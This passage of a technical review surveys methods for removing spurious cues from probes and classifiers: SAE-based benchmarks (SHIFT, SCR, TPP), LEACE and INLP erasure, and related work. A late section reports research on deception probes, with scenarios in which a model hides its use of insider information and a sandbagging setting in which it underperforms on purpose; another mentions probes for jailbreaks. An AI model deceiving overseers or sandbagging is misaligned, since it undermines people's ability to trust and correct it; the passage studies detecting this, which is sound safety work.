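
For the biographies, the test normally measures accuracy in predicting profession. It also uses Amazon Reviews, a collection of product reviews with star ratings. In these reviews, the concept is the product category, such as books or software, and the cue is whether the review is positive.

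The ranking in the third step uses an attribution score:

*I* = (*v* · *w*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀)

Here *v* is the feature's direction, *w* is the weight vector of the cue probe, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the feature's average strengths on texts with and without the cue. If a feature averages 4 in biographies of women and 1 in biographies of men, and *v* · *w* is 0.5, its score is 1.5. A feature with the same averages but a direction at right angles to *w* scores zero, because switching it off can't change the probe's output. Ranking by mean activation difference alone would have given the two features the same rank.

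The probe reads the same layer that the SAE reconstructs, so switching off a feature of strength *f* lowers the probe's score by exactly *f*(*v* · *w*). SHIFT needed integrated gradients because many of its features lie in earlier layers.

The result of the fourth step becomes a score that allows comparison across models and professions:

*S* = (*A*_abl − *A*_base) / (*A*_oracle − *A*_base)

*A*_base is the biased probe's accuracy, *A*_abl is its accuracy after the ablation, and *A*_oracle is the accuracy of a probe trained on the concept directly. For SHIFT on Pythia-70M, these were 61.9, 88.5 and 93.0 percent, so

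*S* = (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 26.6 / 31.1 ≈ 0.86

The ablation therefore closed about 86 percent of the gap. A score of zero means no improvement, and a negative score means the ablation made the probe worse.

The score uses average accuracy, so it can hide differences between groups. SHIFT scores 0.86 whether its features are chosen by a person's judgment or with gender labels. If the same formula used worst-group accuracy, SHIFT would score 0.76 with the person's choices and 0.57 with the labels.

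### Labels for the cue

Unlike SHIFT, SCR needs labels for the cue. These labels have to come from texts in which gender varies separately from profession, because on the ambiguous set the second probe would be the same as the first. Anyone who has such texts with both labels could train a classifier on a balanced set instead, so SCR is more useful for evaluating SAEs than for repairing classifiers.

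Karvonen and colleagues also tested a variant that is closer to SHIFT. It ranks features by their attribution to the biased probe, which requires no labels for the cue, and then uses a language model instead of a person to judge them. The researchers give Claude 3.5 Sonnet five passages that activate a feature and the five tokens that the feature promotes most, and the model rates from 0 to 4 how closely the feature relates to each concept on a list. They then switch off the features rated as unrelated to the intended concept. Scoring the result still requires a balanced set.

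After the researchers refined the prompt on 60 hand-labeled examples, the judge's ratings agreed only moderately with their own. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. The judge tended to mistakenly give a 0 to features related to a concept. In this variant, such a mistake about profession would switch off a feature that the classifier needs.

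Scores with and without the judge's filter had a correlation of 0.81 across SAEs. *SAEBench* leaves the judge out to save money and avoid its biases. The correlation supports that choice for ranking SAEs, but it doesn't show that a language model could find an unknown cue, since the example ratings in the prompt already include one for gender.

### When the probe prefers the concept

The biased probe doesn't always learn the cue. The table gives its accuracy on balanced data for both properties, before and after ablation. The figures after ablation are the best any tested SAE achieved.

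| Model and professions | Profession before | Gender before | Features switched off | Profession after | Gender after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, professor and nurse | 72% | 77% | Gender | 91% | 52% |
| Pythia-70M, architect and journalist | 63% | 86% | Gender | 88% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-2B, professor and nurse | 86% | 64% | Profession | 65% | 83% |
| Gemma-2-2B, architect and journalist | 80% | 69% | Profession | 55% | 94% |

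On Gemma-2-2B, the probe relied mostly on profession, so there was little gender bias to remove. Karvonen and colleagues reversed the task for this model, switching off profession features to improve gender classification. This is a fair test of whether an SAE separates the two properties, but the resulting classifier would not be useful in practice.

Marks and colleagues had found a strong gender bias on the same model. Training details may account for some of the difference. With a large batch size, the Gemma probe matched gender less than 55 percent of the time, while a smaller batch size gave a more even mix. A high learning rate made the direction and strength of the bias less predictable. The property a probe learns from an ambiguous training set therefore depends on how it is trained as well as on the geometry of the activations. Karvonen and colleagues kept only class pairs for which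 the biased probe reached at least 60 percent on both properties, because otherwise ablation would have little to improve.

### A test for data without a built-in cue

Few datasets label both a concept and a cue. Karvonen and colleagues therefore created a second test, Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), which needs only texts each labeled with one of several classes. *SAEBench* runs it on five professions (accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker) and five product categories.

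The test trains a separate probe for each class. It then takes one class, switches off the features with the highest attribution to that class's probe, and measures the loss of accuracy in all five probes. After repeating this for every class, it computes

*S*_TPP = (average loss in the targeted probe) − (average loss in the other probes)

Suppose ablating the dentist features lowers the dentist probe's accuracy from 95 to 65 percent and each of the other probes' accuracy from 95 to 93 percent. The difference is 30 − 2 = 28 points, or 0.28. The difference would be zero if the ablation lowered all five probes' accuracy by 30 points, or if it had no effect, so you can't tell from a low score alone which problem an SAE has.

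TPP tests, without using a biased classifier, whether a small set of features carries one concept and little else. Debiasing depends on this condition, but an SAE can meet it for dentists and architects and still lack a clean feature for gender.

### Which SAEs score best?

Karvonen and colleagues first compared SAEs on layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, switching off up to 50 features. The standard design, which uses an L1 penalty, did worse than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features per token, and JumpReLU SAEs, which set a feature to zero when it falls below a learned threshold. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs both did best on SCR with 20 to 100 active features per token. Karvonen and colleagues report that their findings also held on Amazon Reviews.

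They also repeated the original SHIFT experiment on Pythia-70M with various sets of SAEs:

| SAEs used | Accuracy on professions |
|---|---|
| None | 59% |
| Standard, embeddings and all layers up to the probe's | 88% |
| Standard, embeddings only | 86% |
| Standard, layers only | 84% |
| One TopK SAE at the probe's layer | 90% |

The embeddings-only and layers-only figures closely match those in the 2025 critique of SHIFT. But the last row shows that embedding features aren't necessary, since one better SAE at the layer the probe reads from was enough.

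*SAEBench* extended the comparison to over 200 SAEs of seven designs, averaging over four pairs of professions and four pairs of product categories. Its main results come from switching off 20 features, about as many as a person could inspect. On Gemma-2-2B, the Matryoshka SAE did best on SCR and the standard design did worst. The Matryoshka SAE learns general and specific features together by requiring smaller parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own. It lost its advantage on Pythia-160M, a smaller model.

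Most designs scored lower on SCR as the dictionary grew from 4,000 to 65,000 features. The decline persisted for most designs when the researchers varied the number of ablated features, which suggests that it didn't happen only because 20 features are a smaller fraction of a larger dictionary. They suspect feature splitting, where a larger dictionary divides a concept like "female" into many narrow features, so removing 20 leaves more of the cue behind. The Matryoshka SAE generally improved with size, which fits this explanation because its design preserves general features.

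SCR scores were highest at moderate sparsity, whereas TPP scores kept rising as the number of active features per token increased past 400. The ranking of designs was stable when 5 to 50 features were ablated, but not when 500 were.

### Combining several SAEs

Two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights learn partly different features, so one may have a feature for the cue that the other lacks. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, tried two ways of combining eight SAEs. Bagging trains the eight separately and averages their reconstructions, while boosting trains them one after another, each on what the earlier ones failed to reconstruct. Both methods produce a dictionary that contains every feature from all eight SAEs.

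They ran SCR with 20 ablated features and compared the ensembles to a single SAE and to an expanded SAE with as many features as the whole ensemble. The table doesn't include bagging results.

| Professions | Pythia-160M: single | Expanded | Boosted | Gemma-2-2B: single | Expanded | Boosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor, nurse | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Architect, journalist | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.80 | −0.39 | −0.34 | −0.53 |
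| Surgeon, psychologist | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Attorney, teacher | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.34 | −0.13 | −0.25 | 0.24 |

Boosting had the highest average score in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and profession pair, including those on Pythia-70M, though some of the differences are well within the margin of error. Bagging did worse than a single SAE on Pythia-70M. Gadgil and colleagues suggest this is because the eight bagged SAEs contain near-copies of the same gender features, so switching off 20 features leaves others in place. That can't be the whole explanation, because bagging did better than the single SAE for all four pairs on Pythia-160M.

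Boosting's advantage is less impressive on Pythia-70M, where it scored 0.066 for professors and nurses, compared with 0.039 for the single SAE. That means boosting closed about 7 percent of the gap. The low scores may be due to the standard SAEs that Gadgil and colleagues used, or to the limit of 20 features. The model doesn't explain them, because one TopK SAE at the same layer brought accuracy to 90 percent in the earlier experiment.

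The negative scores on Gemma may be partly due to a small denominator, the accuracy gap between the oracle and the biased probe. In the experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, the biased Gemma probe classified 80 percent of architects and journalists correctly. If the oracle reached 95 percent, the gap would be only 15 points, and a loss of 8 points would give a score of −0.53. The same loss would give about −0.27 on a model with a gap of 30 points.

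Ensembles had no consistent advantage on TPP. The expanded SAE scored highest on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, and bagging scored below 0.02 on all three models.

### Do higher scores mean better SAEs?

Chanin (2026), a co-author of the benchmark, has since concluded in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that researchers should not use SCR or TPP to evaluate SAEs.

Chanin first ran each test five times on the same Gemma-2-2B SAE, changing only the random seed:

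| Test and features switched off | Average score | Smallest reliable difference between two single runs |
|---|---|---|
| SCR, 10 | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 | 0.345 | 0.039 |

With 50 features switched off, the TPP scores of two SAEs would have to differ by almost as much as the average score for us to tell the SAEs apart reliably from a single run of each. The SCR averages are also far below SHIFT's 0.86. Even switching off 500 features closed only about a third of the gap on this widely used SAE.

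A good measure should also rise as an SAE trains. Karvonen and colleagues found that SCR rose on average over 200 million tokens of training, with most of the gain in the first 20 million. Chanin trained SAEs for 1.5 billion tokens and found that both scores fell during training when the test removed 500 features. When it removed 10, SCR still fell for two of the four SAEs.

For a third check, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, so that each SAE's directions could be compared with the true ones. The rank correlation between how closely they matched and the SCR score was 0.65 with 10 ablated features, −0.15 with 100 and −0.64 with 500. Even with 10, a perfect dictionary made from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. One possible reason is that the number of ablated features is fixed. If a perfect dictionary represents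 the cue with one feature, the test also removes nine others, some of which may carry information the classifier needs.

These findings count heavily against using SCR to rank SAEs, and against some of the design rankings above. They count less against debiasing by ablation. If switching off features raises a classifier's accuracy on a balanced set from 72 to 91 percent, the classifier has improved, whether or not the SAE's features match anything real in the model. But choosing how many features to switch off is harder than it appears from the benchmark, and someone without a balanced set can't directly check the choice.

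### Do SAE probes avoid cues better than ordinary probes?

SCR compares SAEs mainly with one another. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared them with methods that need no SAE. They collected 113 two-class datasets, from grammar to news headlines, and trained probes on Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token of each text. An SAE probe used the 16 or 128 features whose mean activations differed most between the two classes. The alternatives included logistic regression and four other standard classifiers trained on the original activations.

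Kantamneni and colleagues chose the best method for each dataset on validation data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without, and compared the two choices on test data. Choosing by test accuracy would have favored the set with more methods. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance was slightly lower than without SAE probes. Adding SAE probes also did not improve average performance when examples were scarce or classes were unbalanced. Validation scores are unreliable when training data is mislabeled, so for that case they compared SAE probes directly with logistic regression, and again found no advantage.

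Part of the apparent success of SAE probes in other work may come from comparing them with weak baselines. When SAE probes took each feature's maximum over all tokens, they beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6 percent of datasets, up from 2.2 percent. The figure fell to 8.7 percent when the ordinary probes also used the whole text, by learning which tokens to weight more heavily.

Spurious correlations should matter most when the test texts differ from the training texts. On eight datasets with such a shift, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. Kantamneni and colleagues then tried to remove spurious features automatically on three of these datasets, without labels marking the spurious cue. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described the top eight features for each task, and OpenAI's o1 ranked them by relevance, with instructions to put spurious ones last. Keeping only the most relevant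 feature raised the area under the ROC curve by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. For the third, they concluded that the probe needed all eight features.

These gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the shift, so cues can't have been the main problem. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room" in English sentences, the best feature had an area under the curve of 0.99. This fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test sentences into French, because the feature didn't fire on the French phrase. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", was too broad but still relevant to the task, so no ranking by relevance would have removed the feature.

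### Finding cues with and without an SAE

The case for using SAEs to expose spurious cues seemed stronger. One of the 113 datasets labels texts as written by a human or by ChatGPT. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that separated the two classes fairly well, with an area under the curve of 0.82, although it fired mainly on periods and other punctuation. The AI-written texts more often ended in a period and the human ones in a space. The probes read only the last token, so they could use this difference to tell the classes apart.

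The researchers then looked for the same cue with an ordinary logistic regression probe. They ran the probe on 2.8 million tokens of general text, and the tokens that activated it most were also punctuation. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recall being surprised that this worked, because they had thought only SAE probes could find such cues. They had already announced a more favorable verdict on SAEs and reversed it in a notice on the original post.

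They did the same with CoLA, a set of sentences labeled as grammatical or not. An SAE feature and a logistic regression probe both identified ungrammatical sentences that the dataset labels as grammatical. A vote by three language models on 1,000 sentences differed from 25 percent of the labels. On the sentences with disputed labels, the feature matched the vote much more often than logistic regression did. But their overall agreement was about the same, so the feature must have matched the vote less often on the other sentences.

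In a 2025 progress update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues give a more favorable account of SAEs as a tool for checking data. They were training probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect requests with harmful intent. The harmful examples came from HarmBench, a set of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and questions. One of the SAE features that best separated the two sets responded to question marks. Only Alpaca contained questions, so a probe could have learned that questions are harmless. The researchers found other formatting differences, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket, and removed them before the main experiment.

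On the cleaned data, ordinary linear probes achieved an area under the ROC curve of 0.999 on new datasets and new jailbreaks. Probes on about 20 SAE features matched them on familiar kinds of data but did distinctly worse on the new ones. Smith and colleagues had expected the reverse, reasoning that a probe with few features would have less opportunity to learn cues. They now think an SAE may represent cues just as well as the concept, in which case sparsity would not favor the concept. They also note that the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, because SAE features had exposed cues that the linear probes might otherwise have learned.

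Smith and colleagues and Kantamneni and colleagues largely agree. Both groups found that SAE features exposed real flaws in their data and that ordinary probes made better classifiers. Smith and colleagues call SAEs "fairly helpful" for debugging datasets and doubt that they would have noticed the question marks using linear probes alone. But they cite the token check by Kantamneni and colleagues and accept that it would probably have worked for them, given more time. The agreement is not fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both projects.

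Neither group tested which method finds more unknown cues or finds them faster. Smith and colleagues didn't run the token check on their data, and Kantamneni and colleagues ran it only after using an SAE to find out what to look for. An SAE has a practical advantage because it splits a probe's evidence into separate features, many of which already have published descriptions, whereas a list of a probe's strongest tokens might show only the most prominent cue. However, the final period and the question mark are single characters, and counting tokens by class, as researchers did with the words in SNLI, would probably have revealed them without a probe.

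## Can a probe be repaired by removing or selecting directions?

Linear probes on a model's full activations usually classify better than probes on SAE features, but they can still rely on a spurious cue. Some methods try to correct this by removing the directions that carry the cue, and others by keeping only the directions that seem to carry the concept.

### Erasing a cue

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) presents iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Using texts labeled for the cue, a researcher trains a linear probe to predict the cue, subtracts the part of every activation that lies along the probe's direction, and trains another probe on what is left. The researcher repeats this until a new probe does no better than chance. One round is rarely enough, because several directions usually carry some information about the cue and each probe finds only one of them.

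INLP doesn't guarantee that a concept is gone after a fixed number of rounds, and each round removes dimensions. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) used it to try to remove parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from BERT's activations. After twenty rounds had removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, a classifier could still predict the part of speech more accurately than always guessing the most common one.

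Belrose and colleagues proved that a much smaller change is enough. No linear classifier can predict the cue better than a constant guess if, and only if, the average activation is the same with and without the cue. They call this property linear guardedness. The proof that equal averages are sufficient starts from the fact that a linear probe's average score on a group of texts equals its score on the group's average activation. With a convex loss such as cross-entropy, variation around that average can only raise the expected loss. The probe therefore does no better than if every text had its group's average activation, and if those averages are equal, it would give every text the same score, which is a constant guess.

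Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. For a yes-or-no cue, it computes

*h*′ = *h* − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(*h* − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)] δ

where δ is the difference between the average activations with and without the cue, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The bracket is a scaled score from the best least-squares probe for the cue, and LEACE subtracts that much of δ. This removes one dimension for a yes-or-no cue and 17 for the 18 parts of speech.

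A simpler method subtracts each activation's component along δ. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found that one such projection hid gender in word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbors.

When researchers use erasure to find out what a model relies on, the size of the edit can affect the result. Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment from *Amnesic Probing* and found that INLP had its largest effect on BERT's predictions at layer 6. LEACE had only a mild effect before layer 8, and its largest effect was at layer 11. The effect at layer 6 may have come from the hundreds of other dimensions that INLP removed.

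LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers on the data used to compute the averages. A nonlinear classifier may still recover the cue, and on new texts the averages will differ slightly.

### Why erasing gender damages profession

When the cue correlates with the concept, removing the cue can also remove part of the concept, as the two-coordinate example from earlier shows. Each biography's activation has a profession coordinate of ±1 and a gender coordinate of ±2. Suppose 90 percent of the men are professors and 90 percent of the women are nurses. The average profession coordinate for men is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, so the average activation is (0.8, 2) for men and (−0.8, −2) for women. Making these averages equal means removing the direction (0.8, 2), which is partly profession.

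LEACE leaves one coordinate, the profession coordinate with 0.8 subtracted for men and added for women. The accuracies in the table are for a least-squares probe trained before or after the erasure, assuming both original coordinates vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Biography | Share of texts | Original activation | After LEACE | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
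| Male professor | 45% | (1, 2) | 0.2 | 99.8% | 64% |
| Female nurse | 45% | (−1, −2) | −0.2 | 99.8% | 64% |
| Female professor | 5% | (1, −2) | 1.8 | 85% | Over 99.9% |
| Male nurse | 5% | (−1, 2) | −1.8 | 85% | Over 99.9% |

Erasing gender lowers worst-group accuracy from 85 to 64 percent, and the mistakes move to male professors and female nurses. Retraining the probe can't help, because only one coordinate remains. Real activations have hundreds of dimensions, so a probe may find more of the profession signal than in this example. But in the ambiguous set, the averages for the two genders are the same as those for the two professions, so LEACE removes the whole average difference between professors and nurses.

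Gender information also remains. Among professors, men are at 0.2 and women at 1.8, even though a new gender probe would find nothing because men and women now have the same overall average.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that this conflict is general. If concept and cue are correlated, and the erased activations still carry a linear signal for the concept, then some linear information about the cue must remain among texts with the same concept label. Let β be the share of men who are professors minus the share of women who are, and let *d* be the distance between the average scores of professors and nurses within each gender. If *d* is the same for both genders, equal averages require that within each profession

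average score of men − average score of women = −β*d*

In the example, β is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and *d* is 2, so the difference is −1.6, as in the table. He and colleagues tested the theory on four image models with 85 pairs of face attributes. After LEACE, information about the erased attribute remained within the groups for all four models. The loss in accuracy on the other attribute roughly matched their prediction.

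The same conflict may explain a result on the biographies. Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to BERT's activations and, within each profession, compared the shares of men and women whom the classifier labeled correctly. The typical difference fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy on professions fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. When they retrained the classifier on the erased activations, accuracy rose to 78.1 percent, but the difference rose to 0.158. Retraining undid about two thirds of the improvement, even though no linear classifier could detect gender across the data as a whole.

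### A probe for the cue also learns the concept

Another weakness of INLP is that it relies on a trained probe to locate the cue. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that such a probe can use the concept even when it doesn't need to. They assumed that separate parts of the activation represent the cue and the concept, and that the cue's part alone is enough to predict the cue perfectly. A probe trained to maximize its margin still gives weight to the concept if the concept also predicts the cue on the texts closest to the boundary, because a little weight on the concept moves those texts farther from the boundary.

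In the biographies with random variation, a least-squares probe for gender has weights proportional to (0.2, 1.22), so its direction is tilted towards profession. A classifier that uses only the profession coordinate ignores gender at first, but after one round of INLP it gives the average male professor a score of 0.65 and the average female professor 1.29, so it now depends on gender. The one remaining dimension still predicts gender to some extent, and a second round removes it, along with all the remaining information about profession.

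Kumar and colleagues found the same kind of damage in real classifiers. They trained RoBERTa to decide whether a hypothesis contradicts its premise, using examples that either all contained a negation word or all lacked one. Negation could not help the classifier learn this task, so removing it should not have affected the classifier. But INLP eventually reduced its accuracy to chance whenever negation correlated with contradiction in the data given to INLP. INLP removed information about the task faster when the correlation was stronger.

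Stopping INLP early doesn't reliably avoid the problem. In an artificial task, Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to detect number words, with sentence length as the spurious cue. At one level of correlation, accuracy began to drop at the seventh removal step. By then, changing a sentence's length moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP began. These results also weaken the reasoning behind *Amnesic Probing*, because a model's accuracy can fall after INLP even if the model never used the erased property.

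LEACE doesn't train a probe, but the difference between averages tilts towards the concept for the same reason. The tilt comes from the data used to locate the cue, which doesn't have to be the classifier's training data. If a researcher computes the averages on a balanced set, the average man is at (0, 2) and the average woman at (0, −2), so erasing the difference leaves profession intact. The negation experiment fits this explanation, because RoBERTa's accuracy did not fall to chance when negation and contradiction were uncorrelated.

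### Erasers that protect the concept

Another approach is to specify what the eraser must preserve. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, developed SPLICE, which makes the averages equal as LEACE does but leaves the covariance between the activations and the task label unchanged. They tested it on biographies of professors and other people, increasing the correlation between profession and gender in the training data. When that correlation was strong, SPLICE had higher average and worst-group accuracy than LEACE on a test set without it.

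This advantage depends on penalizing large weights when retraining the classifier. Holstege and colleagues also proved that any two projections that delete the same directions lead to identical predictions if a linear classifier is retrained without this penalty. SPLICE and LEACE delete the same directions, so SPLICE preserves no more linear information about the concept than LEACE. It probably helps by keeping the concept's signal large enough for a penalized classifier to use with small weights.

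SPLICE can make a larger difference when nobody retrains the classifier, such as when a language model continues a sentence. Holstege and colleagues used prompts about professions to separate stereotypes ("plumber") from facts about gender ("waitress"). In Llama 3 8B, before any removal, a one-unit rise in a profession's factual score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 19.0. That factor fell to 7.7 with LEACE and 13.4 with SPLICE, and both methods largely removed the effect of the stereotypes.

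He and colleagues instead changed LEACE to erase the average difference between men and women within each profession. In the example, male and female professors differ only in the gender coordinate, so the method removes that coordinate and leaves profession at ±1. This is the same idea as comparing how often a feature fires within groups that share a label. After erasure, the activations still predict gender, but only because profession predicts gender.

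On chest X-rays, He and colleagues used a collapsed lung as the concept and a chest tube as the cue. About 88 percent of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 percent of those without. Their method recovered most of the accuracy lost with LEACE. It needs concept and cue labels for every example and some examples of every combination of the two, so it can't run on the ambiguous set.

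### LEACE in the UNMASK comparison

Ravuru and Srivastava used LEACE to erase the surface patterns that UNMASK had found, and how well this worked depended on the task. On natural language inference, erasure clearly harmed BERT, which lost about 15 points on MultiNLI and fell from 80.1 to 62.6 percent accuracy on SNLI. RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI fell only from 84.3 to 82.3 percent.

On CivilComments, by contrast, erasure improved worst-group accuracy for both models:

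| Method | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 58.97% | 55.66% |
| LEACE | 65.41% | 64.55% |
| Retraining the last layer on balanced groups | 71.84% | 72.12% |

Part of this contrast may arise because an inference model needs words like "not", so erasing the direction for negation removes useful information, while the name of a religion is seldom needed to decide whether a comment is toxic. Some of the damage may come from the implementation, which Ravuru and Srivastava describe as an orthogonal projection. LEACE is generally not orthogonal, and Belrose and colleagues chose LEACE's formula because it alters the activations less.

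Last-layer retraining did better than LEACE on CivilComments using the same automatically detected patterns. Rebalancing the data therefore seems a better first choice than erasure on that dataset if a researcher can label the cue and has enough examples that break the correlation.

### Which directions transfer to new kinds of deception?

Erasing a cue requires identifying it first, which is difficult for a concept like deception. The training set may contain many cues, and in the tournament between text features, lying was among those that probes were least likely to learn. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) looked for directions to keep rather than directions to remove.

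They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaging the activations at layer 15 over each response. The training data came from role-playing scenarios in which the model had an opportunity to lie. After they discarded ambiguous cases, 172 deceptive and 59 honest responses remained. They tested the probes on three other situations:

- **Insider Trading Report:** the model, acting as a trader, decides whether to report honestly that it used inside information.
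- **Insider Trading Confirm:** after hiding its use of inside information, the model has to say whether it used any.
- **Sandbagging:** the instructions tell the model to perform badly on purpose on some tasks.

Yoo and Skapars reduced the activations to their top 100 principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the training activations vary most. Using only these components, a probe trained directly on each test situation reached an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.869 to 0.950. The components therefore contained enough information to detect deception in all three situations, but the probe trained on role-playing did not use it well.

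Yoo and Skapars then searched for a better subset of the 100 components. Starting with none, they tried adding each component in turn, trained a probe on the role-playing data each time, and kept the component that most improved AUROC on the new situation. They repeated this until no addition improved AUROC by more than 0.001. They ran the search on four fifths of each test dataset and measured the result on the remaining fifth, rotating through all five parts. On average, the search selected 15 components for Insider Trading Report, 8 for Insider Trading Confirm and 14 for Sandbagging.

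| Probe | Insider Trading Report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-playing, full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-playing, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-playing, components found by the search | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the new situation | 0.936 | 0.869 |

A probe trained only on role-playing can therefore detect deception in other settings almost as well as a probe trained in those settings, if it uses the right components. Insider Trading Confirm provides little evidence about the choice of components, because the original probe already reached 0.874 there.

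The search uses labels from the new situation, though, so it shows that suitable components exist but not how to find them without those labels. Anyone with the labels could train on them directly and get a slightly better probe. Yoo and Skapars treat the search as an upper bound.

### Can someone find those components without the answers?

Yoo and Skapars tried several simple rules for choosing components. Choosing those with the most variance matched the search only on Insider Trading Confirm. Choosing those that the role-playing probe weighted most heavily did no better than using the full activations, so the directions the probe relied on most were the ones that transferred badly.

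Using labels from the new situation only to rank components did not reliably help. This method trains a probe on the new situation, selects the components with the largest weights, and retrains on role-playing using only those components. It worked well on Insider Trading Report but did worse than chance on Sandbagging. A component can separate honest from deceptive responses in both situations but point in opposite directions, so a probe trained on role-playing gives it the wrong sign for the new situation. The search avoids such components because it tests every candidate with weights learned from role-playing.

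Yoo and Skapars then had a language model, GPT-5-mini, judge the components. For each component, it read the eight role-playing examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described how the two groups differed, and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. They instructed it to give low scores to components that reflected surface cues or task-specific wording. No component scored above 6, and 19 scored 6 in both runs.

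On Insider Trading Report, the original probe scored 0.706, the search scored 0.929, and a probe restricted to these 19 components scored 0.881, closing 78 percent of the gap. On Sandbagging, the restricted probe closed only 25 percent of the gap. It did better than a probe on the other 81 components in all three situations. The judge had no access to data from the new situations, so this method could work in practice.

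It is less clear that the judge recognized deception. Several of the components it rated highly contrast denying or deflecting with admitting or giving details. A trader hiding the use of inside information is likely to deny or deflect, but a model can perform badly on purpose without denying anything. The judge may therefore have replaced narrow cues with a broader one, which would fit the small gain on Sandbagging.

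The judge and the search also only partly agreed. Five components appeared in the search results for more than one situation, and the judge gave three of them its top score. A random pick of 19 of the 100 components would include at least three of the five about 5 percent of the time. One of the two that the judge rated lower seemed to contrast medical leave with project updates, yet the search selected it for both Insider Trading Report and Sandbagging.

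The experiment covers one model, one layer and one training dataset. Yoo and Skapars made no causal test, such as ablating the selected components while the model ran, so the descriptions rest on examples that activate each component. A component described as "denial" may respond to something else in those examples, as the reasoning features did.

### Penalizing unintended features

A classifier can also keep all its directions but be penalized for using some of them. *Self-Regularization with Sparse Autoencoders for Controllable LLM-based Classification* (Wu, Yu et al., 2025) applied this idea to SAE features on Mistral-7B-Instruct. They trained an SAE with 65,536 features on general text, then trained it further on the texts of the classification task. The second stage trained features that had never fired on those texts to reconstruct what the active features missed. This should leave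 less task-specific information in the SAE's error term, where removing features can't remove it.

GPT-4o-mini summarized the ten text spans that activated each feature most strongly and rated the feature's relevance to the task as "Yes", "Probably", "Maybe" or "No", following human-written guidelines. Wu and colleagues treated a feature as unintended if it had a clear meaning and was rated anything other than "Yes". This rule is stricter than switching off only obviously irrelevant features.

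They subtracted the unintended features from each activation, as in SHIFT, and trained a logistic regression with an added penalty:

loss = cross-entropy + λ Σᵢ |*w* · *v*ᵢ|

Here *w* is the probe direction, the *v*ᵢ are the directions of the unintended features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is needed because subtracting a feature doesn't remove other features that resemble it. If the SAE has two similar features for greetings and the judge identifies only one, the classifier can still use the other. But its weight vector will then point partly along the identified direction too, which the penalty discourages.

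Wu and colleagues tested the method on toxic chat messages, human preferences between chatbot responses (reward modeling), and the diagnosis of pneumonia or an upper respiratory infection from conversations between patients and doctors. For toxic messages and preferences, the training and test data came from different collections, so cues in the training data could easily fail. The scores are averages over six random seeds:

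| Method | Toxic chat, F1 | Reward modeling, accuracy | Diagnosis, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe with early stopping | 41.0 | 69.0 | 63.2 |
| Best other regularization method | 44.8 | 71.5 | 65.2 |
| Penalty on unintended features | 50.4 | 72.4 | 68.2 |

The toxic chat result is the most convincing. The gain over the best alternative was 5.6 points, and the penalized classifier's score had a standard deviation of 0.6 across seeds. The gain was about one point on reward modeling. On diagnosis, the gain was three points, which was smaller than the standard deviation of 6.1.

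The other regularization methods, such as dropout and penalties on large weights, received no information about which features were relevant. The comparison therefore supports using a language model's judgment of relevance, but it doesn't show that an SAE is the best way to apply that judgment. Overall scores on new data also don't show which cues the classifier stopped using.

### Measuring how entangled the concept and cue are

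Before removing a cue, it would be useful to know whether removal is likely to help. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, proposes training one probe for the concept and another for the cue at the same layer, then computing

entanglement = |*w*_c · *w*_s| / (‖*w*_c‖ ‖*w*_s‖)

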